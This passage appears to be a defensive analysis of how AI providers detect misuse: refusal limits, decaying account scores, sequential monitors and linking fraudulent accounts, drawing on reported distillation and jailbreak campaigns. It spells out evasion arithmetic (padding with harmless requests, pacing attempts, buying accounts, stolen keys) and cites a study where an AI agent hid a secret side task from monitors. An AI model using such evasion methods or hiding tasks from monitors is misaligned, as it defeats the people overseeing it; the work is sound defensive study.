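The mildest response is a delay. A wait of 30 seconds after each refusal barely bothers a student who gets one refusal a week, but it adds 83 hours to a search that needs 10,000 attempts. The delay only works if the service also caps parallel sessions, because a program that runs 100 sessions at once gets through the same waits in 50 minutes. OpenAI uses a different delay as an early step against users who may be breaking its rules. It may hold back an answer until further checks are complete, instead of showing it as the model writes it.

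An error message is more common for volume limits. It often includes a waiting time so that legitimate software can retry at the right time. At OpenAI, failed requests still count towards the limit per minute, so repeatedly resending them doesn't help.

It is better to keep the exact refusal limit secret, since an attacker who knows it is ten can stop at nine. Users still need to know that the limit exists and how to appeal, because some will reach it by mistake.

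The service can also send the account to a person for review. OpenAI suggests that builders consider either this or a hard cap for users who exceed their usage limit. Review is only practical if few users reach the limit. If 50 of a service's 50,000 daily users reach it and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews take about eight hours a day.

### An example with 10,000 attempts

Suppose a service allows each account 60 requests a minute, and an attacker's program needs 10,000 attempts to find a jailbreak. With one account, the search takes about 2.8 hours. If the service also blocks an account for the rest of the day after ten refusals, and nearly all the attempts are refused, the search takes about 1,000 days.

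| Accounts | Time with 60 requests a minute per account | Time with 10 refusals a day per account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 hours | 1,000 days |
| 10 | 17 minutes | 100 days |
| 100 | 1.7 minutes | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 10 seconds | 1 day |

Real volume limits can be far looser than 60 requests a minute. Anthropic's standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5 range from 4,000 to 13,000 requests a minute, depending on the customer's tier. Even at 4,000 a minute, 10,000 short attempts take two and a half minutes. The provider would have to limit each account to ten requests a day to stretch the search to 1,000 days with a volume limit alone, which would make the service useless to most customers. General volume limits therefore mostly protect capacity and control costs. A refusal limit can be much stricter, because most honest users rarely get a refusal.

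Refusal limits also slow people who attack by hand. The red-teamers who tested Constitutional Classifiers++ averaged fewer than two attempts a minute, and a limit of 60 attempts a minute would not have affected someone working at that pace. The person who devised the best strategy took 30 hours, or about 3,400 attempts at the average pace. If nearly all of those had ended in refusals, a limit of ten refusals a day would have made the work take most of a year on one account.

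All this depends on accounts being hard to get in large numbers. With 1,000 accounts, the attacker gets around the refusal limit in a day. OpenAI's first paid tier requires only $5 in payments, so 1,000 accounts would cost $5,000. Even the novice that Clymer and colleagues describe, who has up to $30,000, could afford that. He would also need enough email addresses, phone numbers or cards to open the accounts, and the provider might notice that the accounts are connected. Still, real operators have spread their traffic over many accounts to stay under the limits.

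### Where rate limits fail

Automated agents can make thousands of requests a day for one honest customer. At the middle threshold of the hypothetical service in the first table, 0.5% of harmless exchanges produce a false positive. Someone who sends 20 requests a day would get one about every ten days, but an agent that sends 5,000 would get 25 a day and soon reach a limit of ten refusals.

The service could instead act only when an account has more than ten refusals and they make up more than 2% of its requests. This would spare the agent, but an attacker could stay under the limit by sending 49 harmless requests with each attempt. Making 10,000 attempts would then take 500,000 requests, or about six days at 60 requests a minute and about two hours at 4,000. A limit on the share of refusals therefore only works alongside a tight volume limit. It is probably safer to keep the fixed number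 and raise it for customers whose identity and work the provider has checked.

Shared IP addresses cause similar mistakes. If 300 students behind one school address each send 20 requests an hour, the gateway receives 100 requests a minute from that address. A limit of 60 requests a minute would block many of the students' requests but hardly affect an attacker who switches networks.

Some abuse needs very few requests. A customer who buys a working jailbreak may need only one, and the grant application on the smallpox family of viruses took about an hour. Even large operations may not stand out. The fake dating profiles that Anthropic found sent only about 117 messages a minute on average.

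Limits also differ between products. Anthropic has separate limits for batches, managed agents and a faster version of some models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 each have their own limit, while four older Opus models share one. Separate limits are sensible for managing capacity, but a refusal limit has to count refusals across all of a provider's products. Otherwise, an attacker who uses up ten refusals on one model can get ten more on the next.

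Batch processing lets a customer submit many requests at once and collect the answers later. Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch, enough to run the whole search in the example ten times. An attacker can't use the result of one attempt to improve the next within a batch, so he would probably need more attempts. But if the gateway only checks the account's refusals when the batch arrives, every request in the batch will go through. The service needs to keep counting refusals while it processes the batch, and stop when the account reaches its limit.

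## Judging an account by its history

A refusal limit uses only the past day's refusals, which are a small part of an account's history. The provider usually also knows what the user asked last month, how they paid and where they logged in from. These facts can help the provider tell a persistent attacker from an unlucky customer, but only if it allows for how rare attackers are.

### The signals

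| Source | Signal | What it suggests | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Repeated flags, especially for severe harms | Attempts at abuse | Work in security, medicine or news |
| Content | Near-repeats of a refused request | A search for wording that gets through | The first refusal was a mistake |
| Content | Sudden change of purpose | A new aim, or a stolen key | A new project |
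| Behaviour | Requests day and night at machine speed | A program or a shared account | An honest automated agent |
| Sign-up and payment | Random email address, virtual card | The owner expects to lose the account | A wish for privacy |
| Network | Traffic through a proxy or rented server | A hidden location or a reseller | A company's own private network |

Content signals are the best evidence of what someone wants, but to use them the provider has to keep the text, or at least the classifier's record of it. Sign-up and network signals mostly show that someone is hiding, which doesn't mean they are planning harm. The researcher who planned the bird flu experiments, for example, used a privacy-focused email service with a machine-generated username and reached Claude through a rented American server. He had an obvious reason to hide, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in his region.

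A provider can find near-repeats using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If a new request is very close to one that the classifier refused ten minutes ago, the user is probably rewording it. Zhang and colleagues propose logging a related measure, the distance between a request and the service's usual harmless requests. They also list repeated attempts to get round refusals as a sign of misuse. One rewording is weak evidence, because honest users also try again after a mistaken refusal, but fifteen in an hour are stronger evidence.

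This idea, called stateful detection, is older than today's chatbots. Researchers first tried it on image classifiers, where an attacker repeatedly makes small changes to a picture until the classifier mislabels it. The detector stored recent pictures and flagged accounts that sent too many similar ones. Later attacks got past such detectors by making each picture different enough from the last. Evading detection this way is probably easier with text, because two requests for the same thing may share hardly any words.

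### Which signals go with dangerous users

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reviews 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic matched the accounts' activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack techniques. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) puts the total at 13,873 actions and 482 different techniques.

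Two signals that security teams often rely on proved poor guides. The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so a long list of techniques reveals little about the person. Risk also did not depend on whether someone used a chat page, the API or Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) say in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, the longer version of the analysis, that the patterns challenge the assumption that technical sophistication or breadth of techniques shows how dangerous someone is.

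The stage of the attack was a better guide, since the more dangerous users concentrated on later stages. About 67% of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for "lateral movement", which means working through a network after breaking in. But this signal is getting weaker, because less skilled people can now get an AI model to do later-stage work for them.

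Anthropic expects the software that attackers build around the model to remain a useful signal for longer. In an espionage campaign it stopped in November 2025, the attackers used 30 techniques, about the same number as many medium-risk users. Anthropic still gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100 because the attackers had set Claude up to carry out most of the operation with little human help.

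The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Some of that rise may reflect which cases Anthropic investigated, since the 832 accounts include only banned accounts with enough detail to assess.

The review's main weakness for designing an account score is that it has no honest accounts for comparison. The review helps rank abusers by danger, but hired security testers also move through networks and build software around the model. A provider needs to know how often these signals appear among honest customers before deciding how much weight to give them.

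### Why one flag proves little

Suppose a service receives a million requests, one of which is an attack. If its classifier flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, about the rate at which Constitutional Classifiers++ refused real traffic, it will flag about 500 of them. Even if it also catches the attack, only about one flag in 500 will be correct, and a reviewer who spends two minutes on each will need almost 17 hours to check them all.

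Counting flags by account helps a lot. Take 100,000 honest accounts that each send 100 requests a day, and ten attackers who each make ten attempts. An honest account then gets a false flag about once every 20 days. If false flags fall at random and the classifier catches 85% of attempts, one day's results look roughly like this:

| Flags in the day | Honest accounts | Attackers' accounts | Attackers' share |
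|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 4,880 | 10 | 0.2% |
| At least 2 | 120 | 10 | 8% |
| At least 3 | 2 | 10 | 83% |

In practice, false flags fall mostly on people whose honest work resembles abuse, so three flags are weaker evidence than they seem here. If 500 of the honest accounts belong to security teachers and the classifier flags 2% of their exchanges, about 160 of them will get at least three flags on any given day. The attackers' share of accounts with three or more flags then drops from 83% to 6%, and a provider that suspended all those accounts would mostly suspend teachers.

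### A score that adds up and fades

A provider can keep a running score for each account. Each flag adds points, more for a nerve agent than for an insulting poem, and weaker signals such as a throwaway email address add a fraction of a point. The score should also fade, so that a few false flags don't count against someone for years. A simple rule is:

new score = old score × 0.5^(t/h) + points for the new signal

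Here t is the time since the last update, and h is the half-life, the time an old score takes to lose half its value. As with a token bucket, the provider needs to store only the score and the time of the last update.

If each flag adds one point to a user's score and points have a half-life of seven days, a user who gets one false flag a week never scores above 2. If the provider reviews accounts at 10 points, someone who collects eleven flags in an afternoon reaches that threshold the same day, and someone who gets one flag a day reaches it in 29 days.

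A patient attacker can exploit the fading by waiting 26 hours between attempts. He never reaches 10 points, and he can make about 337 attempts a year. If each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of success, the probability that he gets through at least once is about 29%. The provider can guard against this with a second score that fades more slowly. If that score had a half-life of six months and a limit of 30, he would reach the limit in about five weeks. The score of an honest user with one false flag every 20 days would level off at about 13.

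Suspending accounts can make it much harder to get past a classifier through repeated attempts. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 gets past the classifier, the classifier flags all the others, and the provider suspends an account at its tenth flag. The attacker's chance of success with each account is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%, so he needs about 100 accounts on average to get through once. The automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute reported triggered many flags before it worked, so a rule like this might have stopped it.

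The result depends heavily on the classifier. If one attempt in 100 gets through, the attacker's chance of success with each account is almost 10%, and if one in ten gets through, it is 65%. An attacker who already has a working jailbreak may never be flagged. As with refusal limits, any delay in counting flags gives a program time to make many more attempts.

### Large customers and sensitive fields

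At a false-flag rate of 0.05%, a legitimate customer who sends 50,000 requests a day can expect 25 false flags a day. Under the ten-flag rule, the provider would typically suspend this customer within half a day.

To avoid this, the provider can compare the number of flags with the number it expects for that volume. Random counts with an average of 25 typically vary by about 5, the square root of 25. An alarm set at 45 flags would therefore go off for an honest account on only about one day in 5,000.

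An attacker inside such an account is harder to detect. Ten extra flags in a day would bring a small account to its limit, but on most days they wouldn't bring this one to 45. At that rate, the attacker would add 300 flags over 30 days to an expected 750, while chance variation is only about 27. Checking over several periods can therefore reveal slow abuse that a daily check misses.

Attackers can get this cover by stealing API keys. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who broke into systems linked to European political parties. For a month he ran his campaign entirely on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, switching between them so that his requests blended in with the real owners' requests. In another case, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

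A monthly check would be too slow in the second case, but a sudden change of purpose might show up within hours. If someone starts using the key for a shop's help desk to send requests about breaking into networks, the provider has good reason to suspect that the key was stolen. The flags are then evidence about the thief, and the owner needs a warning and a new key.

The expected number of flags should also depend on the customer's field. At a false-positive rate of 2%, a security school that sends 1,000 requests a day gets about 20 false flags. The provider can estimate this rate from similar customers or from the school's own past traffic. But an attacker can falsely claim to run a security school, and if a customer breaks the rules from the first day, its past traffic makes abuse look normal. The dating-app studio could have passed a check for sudden changes by continuing its deception.

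### Tasks split into harmless-looking parts

Adding up flags doesn't help if an attacker splits a task so that no request gets flagged. A sequential monitor tries to catch this by estimating, after each new message, how likely it is that the requests in the conversation so far together serve a harmful goal.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups, including a sequential design that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025. They used 582 harmful tasks from Chen and colleagues' work, each split into three to thirteen requests (median seven), and 583 harmless tasks split the same way. A language model played an agent that carried out the requests with simulated tools such as email.

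Each monitor gave a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Pramod and colleagues let it flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations, then measured how many harmful ones it caught. They also checked whether its first flag came at a useful time, between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the overall goal. In one example, an agent commits to sending a fake login email at message 25 and forwards the stolen passwords at message 68. A first flag at message 25 is well timed, but one at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

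These are some of the results when Google's small Gemma 4 model did the monitoring:

| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's latest message | 78% | 33% |
| Whole conversation, judging all the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| Whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant extracts, which it then scores | 93% | 50% |
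| User requests and tool results, with one of Chen and colleagues' prompts | 94% | 14% |

Monitors that read the whole conversation are better at catching split tasks, but they often flag them too early. In a sample of 21 early flags, most fell on preparatory steps that caused no direct harm, and one came before any harmful content. An early flag is a serious problem if it triggers an automatic block, because the block may interrupt legitimate work. It matters less if it only adds a few points to an account score while the provider waits for more evidence.

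The allowance of 10% false positives is a bigger obstacle. A service with 100,000 harmless conversations a day would get up to 10,000 false flags. A flag multiplies the odds of abuse by the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, divided by the share of harmless ones it flags. That factor is about 9.4 for a monitor that catches 94% at a false-positive rate of 10%, and 1,700 for a classifier that catches 85% at 0.05%. Providers could use a sequential monitor like these to choose which conversations get a more careful check, but they should not suspend accounts on its flags alone.

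The monitors also often flagged conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. On most models, the monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the harm never happened. The flags may be useful for an account score, since the user still made the request.

Another part of the benchmark covers prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in an email or web page to take over an honest user's agent. The monitor that evaluated all the tasks together was barely better than chance at detecting this. The one that evaluated the agent's latest action almost always gave hijacked conversations higher scores than harmless ones. But the user is the victim here, so the provider shouldn't simply add the flag to their account score.

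Real attackers would probably be harder to catch. One Gemma model wrote all the agent's messages and simulated the tools, and nobody adapted the attacks to get past the monitors. The timing figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold on the same data they used for testing. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the share of well-timed flags for the Gemma monitors fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

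An attacker can also hide a task among unrelated requests, and Chen and colleagues found that this makes the task harder to recognise. Giving a monitor more history may not solve this. Pramod and colleagues cite related work by Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026), in which an AI agent spread a secret side task over a series of proposed code changes. Monitors that were simply given more of the history missed the side task, and only a monitor that kept track of suspicious details as they built up caught it.

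The same approach could help detect people who spread work over several sessions, as the Iranian malware developer did. After each session, the monitor could save a short note on anything odd, such as a copied login page, and reread its notes at the next session. It would process much less text than if it reread the earlier sessions in full.

### Comparing and summarising many conversations

Some patterns appear only when a provider compares many exchanges. A French advertising agency used Claude to write political articles for about 70 fake news sites. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, many of them rewritten from real journalism. Any single article could pass for ordinary news writing, but the agency always asked for the same output format and exact lengths, and it had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences.

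A fixed format is weak evidence of abuse, because honest publishers also automate their work. Opposite slants on the same story are much harder to explain innocently. Batch-level monitoring can find both by grouping requests that share long passages or the same source story. In several influence operations, Anthropic found files of political instructions that the operators reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

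Summaries let human reviewers look at far more traffic than they could read in full. A language model first summarises each conversation in a sentence or two, then condenses those summaries into a paragraph about the whole account. If an account has 400 conversations a week and each takes three minutes to read, a full review takes 20 hours. Reading 400 one-sentence summaries at five seconds each takes about 33 minutes, and reading the account paragraph takes less than a minute.

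A summary can easily leave out the detail that matters. "The user drafted progress reports on protein research" would accurately summarise the toxin researcher's work, but it would omit that he told Claude to keep the substances vague. The summariser therefore needs instructions to keep odd details, and reviewers need to read the original text before they act. They should also read some conversations that the summariser labelled harmless, to find out what it misses.

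Even a well-chosen group of accounts may be doing mostly legitimate work. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had both legitimate and harmful uses. A link to such an institution justifies a closer look, but it would be weak grounds for accusing someone of weapons research.

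Attackers who test a service systematically leave a clearer pattern. Anthropic found that an organisation trying to copy Claude had sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's reasoning. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but some techniques worked, and the organisation then used them in a larger campaign.

Thousands of rejected requests with the same aim are hard to mistake for normal use. If one account had sent them all, a ten-flag rule would have stopped the test almost immediately. But if the organisation sent ten from each of 1,200 accounts, no account would have looked unusual for long. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts took part or when it noticed the test. The case shows that probing leaves evidence, but that evidence apparently didn't lead to action in time, since the larger campaign went ahead.

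### Who may keep and read the records

These methods all need records, and customers often send AI services their most confidential work. Google keeps Gemini API requests, their context and the answers for 55 days to look for abuse. Automated systems scan the traffic, and authorised employees may read anything those systems flag. Staff may also review a project that consistently looks suspicious. Google says it doesn't use these logs to train models.

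Deleting conversations after 55 days protects customers, but a reviewer in May can't reread a conversation from February. An attacker who spreads a project over six months can count on the early parts being deleted. The provider could keep the account's score for longer than the text, but then nobody could check whether the old flags were mistakes, even if the customer appealed.

Zero data retention, an arrangement like Microsoft's opt-out for confidential work, takes this further. A flag can still count towards the account's score, but the provider can't go back and compare conversations. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a platform that used such an arrangement to hide what its customers were doing. The platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application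 for work at a military research institute to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and better evade the immune system.

The classifier blocked every exchange connected with that request, so the immediate protection didn't need stored text. But after Anthropic banned the accounts it found, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention, and Claude later helped edit the results of the same research. Anthropic concludes that safe access to this kind of biology requires data retention as well as evidence about the account and the institution behind it.

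Hospitals and law firms may have a duty to keep their records away from outsiders, and Anthropic's report also shows why they might worry. The Chinese company Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. Anthropic found in them surveillance data about one person and working login details from several large Chinese companies. The people who sent this material thought they were using Moonshot's own model and could not have known that Anthropic would receive it. Anthropic also says that secrets researchers accidentally disclose can help governments defend against biological threats. A company with valuable research could reasonably see that as a reason to insist on zero data retention.

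One compromise is to store text only when a classifier flags it. This keeps most customers' work private and gives reviewers the evidence they need for an appeal. It doesn't help with split tasks or the fake news sites, where each request looks harmless and may never be flagged. A provider could instead keep all conversations briefly and use an automated monitor to compare them before deleting them, with staff reading only the suspicious ones. This catches more abuse, but customers have to trust the provider to delete the rest.

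The GDELT Project, which uses language models to process news from around the world, wants account history to replace much of the filtering. Its *A Vision For The Future Of LLM Trust & Safety* criticises filters for blocking articles about discrimination, minority religions and LGBTQ+ people. A news organisation can't use a model that refuses to summarise part of its coverage, and a law firm can't use one that silently drops documents from a case. The project proposes that providers learn each customer's "pattern of life" and react when it changes, as security teams do with computers on a company network.

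Under this proposal, a newsroom could keep using the service even if 10% of its exchanges regularly broke the content rules. A sudden rise in that rate would prompt a person to review the account, and they might find that the cause was just a big news story. New customers would face much stricter filtering until they built up a good record.

The complaint is plausible, but GDELT offers no error rates to support it. Its proposal would also rely more on account history, so providers would have to keep more of it, and customers with zero data retention would get little benefit. Providers would still need to block individual exchanges about CBRN weapons, because a single answer could help someone build one before a pattern appears. The proposal makes more sense for news and customer service, where one bad answer does little harm and a mistaken block can stop a business from working.

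## Linking accounts that belong to one operator

Refusal limits, running scores and suspensions all apply to a single account, so an attacker can escape them by opening another. If a new account costs ten cents, he can replace a suspended one with a few minutes' work. To do better, the provider has to make accounts more expensive or identify which ones belong to the same operator.

Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) analysed it for peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. Such a network might keep a file on five computers so that one dishonest owner can't destroy it, but this doesn't help if all five are one computer under different names.

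A network can require each member to prove that it has its own resources, for example by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. Douceur proves that an attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest member can pass as 50 members. If the network doesn't test everyone at the same time, the attacker can pass as any number of members, because one computer can solve their puzzles one after another. Letting existing members vouch for new ones also fails once an attacker controls enough of them. Douceur concludes that a large network needs a central authority to tell its members apart.

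An AI provider can act as that authority, but it doesn't know who its customers are, so it has to rely on phone companies, card issuers and governments. Its checks are only as reliable as theirs. A phone check has the same weakness as puzzles solved one after another, because a dealer can use one SIM card to open accounts on hundreds of platforms.

### What a new account costs

The attacker who gets past the classifier once in 1,000 attempts and loses each account at its tenth flag needs about 100 accounts on average. He still has a 37% chance of no success after 100 accounts, and he needs about 300 for a 95% chance of at least one success.

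The cheapest sign-up checks ask only for a phone number. Dealers rent out numbers and forward the confirmation code to the buyer. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes an index that tracks the daily price of this service in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) lists the ready-made accounts that sellers advertise, though nobody tested whether they work.

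| What the attacker buys | Price of one | Price of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone verification, UK | $0.10 | $10 |
| Phone verification, US | $0.26 | $26 |
| TikTok account with a verified identity | about $3.20 | $320 |
| Phone verification, Japan | $4.93 | $493 |
| Access to OpenAI's first paid tier | $5 | $500 |
| New account on X | $9 | $900 |
| Older account on X | $20 | $2,000 |
| Amazon cloud account | $30–70 | $3,000–7,000 |

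Few of these prices are for AI services, so they only give a rough idea of what an attacker would pay. But even the highest price listed is well within the $30,000 budget of the novice that Clymer and colleagues describe, which would buy 100 accounts at $300 each. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) quotes Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, calling the costs of phone verification "absolutely trivial".

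The real costs are higher because some purchases fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large dealer and over 90% of the time with another. If buyers also pay for failures, a price of $0.26 becomes about $1.24 per working account with the first dealer and at most $0.29 with the second. Much of the difference depends on whether the dealer uses virtual numbers, which platforms can often recognise, or numbers from physical SIM cards, which look like those of ordinary users.

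The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Those prices do little to protect a provider that also accepts British numbers, since an attacker can buy those instead. Rejecting British numbers would stop him but would also shut out every honest customer in Britain. A Russian law against registering accounts for other people had a similarly limited effect, because dealers stopped selling Russian numbers but continued to sell those of other countries.

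A waiting period isn't very expensive to get around either. On X, according to DomainTools, one seller charges only $11 more for an older account than for a new one, probably because thousands of accounts can age at the same time. A provider can watch for accounts that do nothing for months and then suddenly send requests in bulk.

Linking accounts can raise the attacker's costs much more. Suppose he opens accounts in batches of 20, using one payment card for each batch. If the provider notices the shared card and counts the 20 accounts' flags together, the whole batch is allowed ten flags instead of 200. He then needs about 2,000 accounts on average, which cost $10,000 at $5 each. He can avoid this by using a different card, phone number and network for every account, but that also takes money and work.

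### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

The largest published examples of linked accounts come from Anthropic's reports on illicit distillation, which means covertly collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so companies there must reach it through intermediaries or false accounts. All the attributions below are Anthropic's own.

The first report, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), attributes over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI developers. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each in total over the campaigns.

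The developers used proxy resellers. Such resellers spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that offer Claude, and they replace each account that a provider bans. One of the resellers the developers used ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It also mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the campaign harder to detect.

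In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators and White House officials about a campaign by operators it linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. Eastland reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* that Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in the letter. Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June.

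By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. This period overlaps with the one in the letter, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic also attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in the same three months and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

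Some of this traffic came from ordinary people. Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, and Xiaomi replayed conversations its users had already had with Xiaomi's models. SenseTime instead bought transcripts from data vendors, which had got them from intermediaries that recorded their customers' use of Claude.

Divided among the accounts, even enormous campaigns look small:

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges or requests | Period | Average per account per day |
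|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, June letter | almost 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 days | about 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 day | under 860 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 days | under 6 |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 days | about 13 |

Some accounts must have been busier than these averages, but 860 exchanges a day is one every 100 seconds, far below a limit of 60 requests a minute. Six a day is fewer than many people send in one conversation. A volume limit low enough to stop the Moonshot accounts would make the service useless to almost everyone else. A refusal limit would not help much either, because most of the requests were for ordinary work such as programming.

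Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and outsiders can't check the attributions from what it has published. The accused companies' responses do little to confirm or refute them. According to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not answer a request sent outside business hours. Alibaba had no comment on the June letter.

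China's Commerce Ministry has said that there is "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation of a ministry statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, also includes the argument that distillation is common in both countries. It is common, but companies usually distil their own models or have permission. NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* relays a news report that China has since opened investigations into DeepSeek and Moonshot. The investigations don't prove the claims about customers' data, but they suggest that the authorities took those claims seriously.

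Anthropic also got little sympathy in February. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that commentators pointed to accusations that Anthropic had itself gone too far in collecting data, for example by scraping Reddit. Those accusations may affect how people view Anthropic's complaint, but they aren't evidence of whether the accounts were fraudulent.

### How accounts give each other away

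Providers link accounts by looking for things that unrelated customers rarely share. Anthropic noticed that the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. This suggested that one operator was spreading its traffic across the accounts to send more requests and avoid detection.

Network addresses and metadata, the technical details that accompany each request, can also link accounts. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. But Anthropic says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

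Repeated prompts are a useful sign of abuse when the individual requests look innocent. Anthropic's example is a prompt telling the model to act as an expert data analyst, which thousands of honest customers might write. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Sign-up data can also link accounts. DomainTools recommends looking for accounts opened in sequence, email addresses that follow a pattern, identical hardware and forms completed faster than anyone can type. These signs can reveal a batch of accounts before any of them sends a request. Later, the accounts may react to the same event. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

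A provider can combine these signals in a graph, where each account is a point and each shared feature is a line between two points. Lines get more weight when fewer accounts share the feature, so a payment card used by three accounts counts as strong evidence, and a university network with 3,000 users counts for almost nothing. Groups of accounts connected by many heavily weighted lines probably have the same operator.

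### False links

The number of possible links grows much faster than the number of accounts. With 100,000 accounts there are about 5 billion pairs. If one in a million pairs of unrelated accounts shares some feature, linking accounts by that feature produces about 5,000 false links. If one operator has 100 accounts that all share the feature, they add 4,950 correct links, so about half of the links are wrong.

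Requiring two shared features would remove nearly all of these mistakes if coincidences were independent, but some have a common cause. Colleagues in one office share a network, working hours and often a company card. Customers of the same popular app may all send its standard instructions along with their questions, which makes their prompts look coordinated.

Following links from account to account makes the problem worse. If A shares a card with B, and B shares a network with C, a simple program will put all three in one group. Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, and one in 50,000 pairs of unrelated accounts shares a feature. Each account then has two false links on average. If those links fall at random, following them will join about 80% of the accounts into a single group. Real coincidences cluster in offices and schools, so the groups are usually smaller, but one wrong link can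 still connect an honest company to a fraud ring.

Home internet connections cause another kind of false link. Some proxy services send their customers' traffic through ordinary households, so an attacker may share an address with an innocent family. Okta, which sells login and identity software, warns that such addresses often have little or no history of abuse, which makes blocking them risky. Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used these connections, along with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards.

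A provider needs to check the links that connect a group of accounts before it punishes the whole group. For example, if removing one shared address would split a group of 500 accounts into two halves, the provider should examine that address more closely. It should also treat a shared card and a shared network as different kinds of evidence, and require both before adding one account's flags to another's.

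### Finding the whole network before banning it

Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious proxy accounts to a particular organisation instead of banning them one at a time. Banning single accounts achieves little when the operator has thousands more, and the operator can learn from which accounts are banned. An operator who loses only the accounts that share a payment card knows to stop sharing cards between accounts.

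When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second one. At $5 each, replacing 5,000 accounts would cost $25,000, a small sum for a company that trains large AI models. If Anthropic had known about both pools and banned them together, Alibaba would at least have had to build a new one before continuing. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so removing a shared reseller can disrupt several campaigns at once.

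The disadvantage of waiting is that the abuse continues. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, each day of waiting would have allowed nearly 3 million more exchanges. Waiting makes even less sense if an account is asking for help with a weapon, because a single answer may matter. But the provider's classifiers can keep blocking harmful requests while it investigates.

An operator may return even after a thorough ban. After investigating the platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude, Anthropic banned all the accounts it had connected to the platform and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator was back within days, and within weeks he was developing the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Records of an old network are still worth keeping, because knowing an operator's habits can help the provider recognise him when he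 returns.

### Proxy resellers

Many customers of proxy resellers only want a lower price, or live where the provider doesn't offer its service. Okta found discounts of 70% to 90% on subscriptions. One reseller of Claude had 881 users, 872 of them active, and another had fewer than 1,000. Both are small compared with the networks that Anthropic describes, but Okta looked at only a fraction of the market.

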